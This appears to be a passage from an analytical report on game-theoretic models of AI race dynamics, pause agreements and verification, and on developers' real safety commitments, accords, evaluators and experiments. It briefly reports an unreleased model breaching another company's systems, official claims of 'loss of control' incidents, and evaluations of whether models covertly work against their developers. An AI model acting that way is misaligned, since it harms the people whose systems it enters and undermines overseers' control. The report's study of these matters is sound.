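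Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Two features of the model complicate this conclusion. When breaches are discovered only after a lag, firms keep pacing because each threatens to race forever once it discovers one. But both firms would do better to resume pacing after a small breach, so they might forgive it, which would presumably shorten the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained. The model also treats a system as harmless until it is deployed. Fudenberg and Koh cite a report on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally, so hiding such a system may be more dangerous than the model implies.

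*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes instead that a developer can stop only once, and that danger comes from building new capabilities and not from having them. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competing firms develop the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. In one example, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. With one set of parameter values, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time and two rivals would stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5.

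If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In that case, when one firm stops first, its rival pulls ahead and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop.

*Racing to Ruin* also comes closest to giving developers lasting private types. Each firm is either rational or a reckless type that never stops, like the rigid governments in Bac and Raff's tariff wars. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rational firm would prefer to stop immediately if its rival did too, and find that the outcome depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

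When firms trust each other only moderately, modestly faster detection can make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait to find out before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, a firm loses little by stopping first, and the good equilibrium returns.

### Races in which rivals do not know each other's strength

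Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a single race between two states for a military technology such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. Each unit of safety lowers the state's performance in the race by one unit. The state with better performance is more likely to win, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a small lead matters.

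The model covers races in which the states know nothing about capabilities, each knows only its own, or both know both. Public information can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose that each state cares only about winning without a disaster and that m is 4. If the states learn that they are equally capable, the model's formulas imply that each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If they learn that one is ahead by 1, the leader chooses full safety, the other state chooses about 0.32, and the chance of disaster falls to about 15%. At m = 10, equally capable states would choose a safety level of 0.2.

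Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is, on balance, less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In that case, the added danger when close rivals learn that they are close outweighs the reduced danger when distant rivals learn that they are far apart. They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the Manhattan Project, in which American uncertainty about Germany's progress encouraged haste. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

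This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for revealing internal progress because information plays a different role in each model. When developers pace each other over time, information lets each one respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response deters breaches. In a single race there is no later response, so information only affects how hard each side competes. Disclosing capabilities is therefore safer as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one. Neither model gives a state or firm private information about the danger itself.

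### How long verification can support a pause

An agreement to pause frontier development must also last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that both stop advancing, one six months behind the other. Their stocks of computer chips keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can move faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it restarted after two years. The leading country would therefore have less time to detect the restart and respond.

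Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances while the other waits, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that cheats and is caught in time gets 1.0. It risks 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

Monitoring that gives this chance over 12 months is worthwhile, because it costs less than the 1.5 each country gains from the agreement. As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work faster and the cost rises. It exceeds the gain once the time falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to month 31.8. Alternatively, a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5. If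 the lagging country has as many chips as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, so no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than its critics expect, because verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead. Gan's result is compatible with this for short pauses, but suggests that the same inspection system protects less each year unless it improves.

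The danger of a race can also make the punishment for cheating less credible. Gan's basic payoffs assume that a race is unpleasant but survivable. The scenario behind the calibration is much more dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% under a 36-month pause. At those odds, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable and the threat more credible. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement is self-enforcing only between about month 6 and month 10.

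These dates depend largely on the payoffs and monitoring costs, which Gan stresses are illustrative. The game covers one review of the agreement at a time and does not solve for repeated renewal or renegotiation. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that each country's payoffs are common knowledge.

No published model appears to combine private risk levels, repeated dealing and renegotiation in an agreement between developers. The invented example suggests two problems such a model would have to handle. First, a developer that asks to relax the rule on risky systems reveals that it has one, since the rule does not bind safe developers. Its rival may then demand tougher terms, and a developer that foresees this has a reason to stay quiet and cheat. Second, when one developer turns out to be permanently safe, the agreement will fail unless the parties replace it with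 one that compensates the risky firm. Malcomson's result that workers with lasting private types cannot fully reveal them may have a counterpart here, but in his model a worker's type does not endanger other workers.

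## How AI developers have made, revised and checked safety commitments

AI developers have published safety promises since 2023, and in 2026 several began making joint promises. The record is short, and most of it comes from the companies themselves or from news reports. It is still the most direct evidence on whether firms that privately know their own risk levels restrain themselves when no court forces them to.

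### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic was still committed, regardless of what other developers did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk at an acceptable level.

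Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026. In version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

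Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge before any rival had tested it, because it expected that keeping it would one day do more harm than good. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic concluded that the pledge would not be self-enforcing when it mattered most.

Changing the promise was easier than raising a tariff cap, because Anthropic had made it to the public and nobody could demand compensation. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026. Weakening the promise probably harmed Anthropic's reputation more than anything else. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list of complaints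 that includes this change, and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

An appendix to the policy contains three narrower promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that make AI progress twice as fast.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
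- **Every close competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor finds a better protection.** If Anthropic could adopt the protection at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out a close competitor whose safety nobody can verify. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. A party to the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until it sees a breach, whereas Anthropic promises to delay alongside close rivals only after it sees strong evidence that all of them are being careful. If there are four such rivals, all of them safe, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to prove it, the chance that all four can is only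 41%.

Under a clause in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared in April 2025.

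OpenAI's escape clause, which lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a system without comparable ones, differs from those in trade law in two ways. Its trigger is easier to check, because a rival's release is public and political pressure is not, although whether the rival's safeguards are comparable is still a matter of judgement. It is also less restrictive, because OpenAI makes that judgement itself, owes no compensation, and does not have to wait before using the clause again. The only real penalty is having to acknowledge the change publicly. The clause also works badly as a threat to a careless rival, since weaker safeguards at OpenAI would endanger everyone and not just the rival.

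The clause may not last. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, but in August announced that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

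### From separate promises to joint ones

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for developers to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises its three steps:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

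Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the other steps depend on other parties. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to NDTV Profit, not legally enforceable. CNA reported the dates that the White House announced after meeting the signatories on 3 December.

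| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, which are to monitor models' alignment and keep models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord |

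A company could meet all four milestones and still develop its models as fast as it liked. The milestones concern inspection, which burdens a company much less than a pause would, so each signatory can comply without worrying much about whether the others do. This makes the accord easy to keep, but compliance will be weak evidence of whether the companies would accept a more burdensome limit. The accord may be more useful later if the audits work, because companies negotiating a real limit would start with some way of checking it.

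Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also planning their own standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei's call in September. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies want to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

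A small group should find it easier to agree, as under GATT's principal supplier rule. But a tariff cut mostly benefited the largest exporter, whereas the benefits of safety restraint spread more widely. If three developers hold back dangerous systems, Meta and SpaceX, which signed the accord but were not among the three, would share the lower risk and could also take customers from them.

### What outsiders can see, and how soon

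These promises can support a self-enforcing agreement only if somebody can tell whether a developer has kept them. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let outsiders examine models and records they had kept private. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Depending on the assessment, the four firms may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question OpenAI's researchers.

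| Who looks | What they examine | Who learns the result | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI, and the public through reports | No date announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, and the public through reports | No date announced |
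| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI, and the public through reports | No date announced |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models while they are still in training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings | During training for OpenAI, later for others |
| METR at Anthropic | Models and safety practices | The public | Agreed in October, first findings in November |
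| Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | Nearly unredacted reports | The public, through written comments | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days |

METR's work at Anthropic has been the quickest to produce information a rival could use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That looks close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, but Anthropic specified in July that AI progress must actually double in speed. Progress that is twice as fast as it would have been without AI tools is not enough, because other factors may be slowing it down at the same time. An outsider could therefore measure the acceleration accurately and still not know whether Anthropic's threshold has been met.

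In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. If that means Anthropic now considers a model highly capable, the two promises to delay could apply. Anthropic would also have to complete an external review of any risk report about such a model that it publishes with important omissions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish their concerns as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

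Without such a review, outsiders depend on Anthropic's own reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier, so a change made just after that date could stay out of the reports for about seven months. Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination. In the pacing model, restraint survives only if rivals detect secret progress quickly enough, and a developer whose models are speeding up their own development could make a lot of progress in seven months.

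In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary from December, thezvi argues that the companies are doing good things by letting evaluators in but, partly to protect their intellectual property, are not giving them the employee-like access they promised. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an assessor who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. This is presumably why Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who depend entirely on such companies for their income and reputation.

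State laws are another source of information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, as enacted in 2025, to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI notes that both laws built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since written separate documents to meet legal requirements, and OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond them. thezvi reads Anthropic's separate document as a sign that companies will submit one version for the law and use another in practice. Amodei wants federal legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, which would leave companies less room to do this.

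Who receives an audit matters as much as what it contains. If only a board committee or a state office reads it, a rival learns nothing and cannot respond to a breach. If it is public, a risky developer may learn that its rival is permanently safe and will never retaliate, which destroyed the agreement in the audit illustration. METR, which now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, could in principle act as Myerson's mediator and tell each company only whether the other was keeping to an agreed rule. Neither company has announced such an arrangement, and they have not yet agreed on a rule for METR to check.

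### What competition law allows

American competition law is an obstacle to developers paying each other or trading market share, and probably also to a simple agreement to pause.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without hearing any justification, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. A joint promise not to release new models looks much like a limit on output. The developers would argue that their purpose was safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' society, which had banned its members from competing on price and claimed that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

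Payments face a similar obstacle. In 2013 the Court decided that a drug company may break the law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its drug, even as part of a patent settlement. A developer that paid another to postpone a model would not even have a patent dispute to justify the payment.

A company can lawfully pause on its own, because the antitrust prohibition applies to agreements. Competitors can also generally share safety research, set technical standards, and lobby together for a law that binds them all. That may be why Amodei puts his speed limits into proposed legislation, although he also argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors fall between unilateral action and agreement, because the company makes them alone but they depend on what others do.

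The exemptions now under discussion would not change much. According to Kitson, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would help developers warn each other but would not cover a joint pause or a payment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that collective safety mattered more than obtaining an exemption first, and pointed out that airlines have cooperated on safety for decades. That comparison supports sharing research and incident reports, but it offers less support for a pause, because airlines do not agree with each other to reduce flights.

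### Races in the laboratory

No company has yet had to decide whether to keep to a costly joint pause, so experiments are a possible substitute for real cases. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people who chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

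In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), each player earns 1.0 per round if both play Safe and 2.0 if both play Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the players split it if they are level. But the winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finishes behind always keeps the earnings from each round.

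These rules give the following expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, which is the average length.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59.0 each | 59.0 each | 59.0 each |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61.2 each | 27.2 each | 6.8 each |
| One plays Unsafe once, the other never | 109.2 for the first | 103.0 for the first | 99.4 for the first |

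When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who race do slightly better than two careful ones, so they face no dilemma. At the higher risk levels, racing is ruinous if both players do it, but a player who makes a single Unsafe move still wins the whole prize at little risk if the rival does not respond.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting data, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. They found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. People's general attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The large reward for getting slightly ahead may explain this.

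The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals, with a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round raising the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 80% in the fullest analysis. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been careful, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates imply that a lead no longer made that player more careful.

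Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies spread when they earn more. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three risk levels, but it fits best when players choose largely at random, so it offers little support for any particular explanation of how they reason.

Pham and colleagues ran the same race with language models as players. They tested seven models in races of two to five companies, after using 41 short questions to check whether each model understood the game. Models could often recall the rules but still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to express their choice, could change how they played even though the rules were the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to risk and to their rivals. The number of companies had no consistent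 effect, and any effect would be hard to isolate because the payoffs change too. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1.0 per round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 per round in a five-company race.

Pham and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the models, prompts and settings they tested, and that language models cannot replace human participants. Their results are therefore evidence about the models and not about how companies behave.

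The human experiment is a little more relevant to companies. Its main pattern, that players become careless after a rival does, resembles OpenAI's clause and the reasoning behind Anthropic's rewritten policy. But the players could see each other's moves after every round, while developers can hide theirs for months. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, while a developer's accident could harm its rivals and the public. The players also had no agreement to keep, reopen or audit, so the experiment is evidence about how people behave in a race without promises. An experiment that added a private risk level and a promise to hold back would be much closer to the question.

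### Restraint that pays on its own

A company that holds back may be keeping a promise to its rivals or protecting itself. In the audit illustration, a developer lost 4 by pausing and each firm lost 3 from a risky release, so a developer would pause only if it could count on its rival to do the same. A developer that would lose more than 4 from an accident would pause whatever its rival did.

OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026, which Axios reported, probably belongs in the second category. Its own models had broken into another company's systems, so it had strong reasons to prevent a repeat. Those reasons have since grown stronger. ITPro reports that California is suing OpenAI and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Legal liability turns the first type of restraint into the second.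 If the developer in the illustration also had to pay for the harm to its rival, it would lose 6 by releasing and would pause without any agreement. Amodei argues that new AI laws should leave such liability in place.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to classify. The Straits Times reported that the company had put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security. Amodei said no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work benefits Anthropic whatever its rivals do, but the delay also had a direct cost, and no rival had promised to match it.

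Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough measure of how much restraint the company will adopt without its rivals. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a delay meant to keep AI systems from speeding up their own development out of human control. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, so Anthropic was willing to adopt roughly a sixth to a quarter of the recommended delay alone. Plausibly, it would find the remaining 46 to 76 days worthwhile only if its rivals also held back. But Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, so the company could also be starting small, as governments do with trade agreements, or learning how to run a delay before extending it.

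Some of Anthropic's other commitments would probably survive without any rival's cooperation. The company sets public safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal, a better method of testing its own safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months early. A goal met early may restrain a company no more than a tariff cap restrains a government that prefers a lower tariff. But Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting this goal when it set it, so the goal was not empty.

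Amodei gives another reason why restraint can benefit a company. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It does not depend on threats, so renegotiation cannot undermine it. However, it rewards only what recruits and customers can see. It may well persuade a company to publish a risk report or admit an evaluator, but it gives the company much less reason to hold back a system that only its own staff know to be dangerous.

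It is still unclear what the companies would do if their rivals agreed to stop. Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, Anthropic faces an assurance problem, which better verification might solve. If he would not, verification would not produce a pause, although it could still support a slower pace. Shorter delays offer an easier test. If OpenAI and Google adopt waiting periods and Anthropic then lengthens its 14-day period, that would be the first good evidence that one developer's restraint depends on another's.
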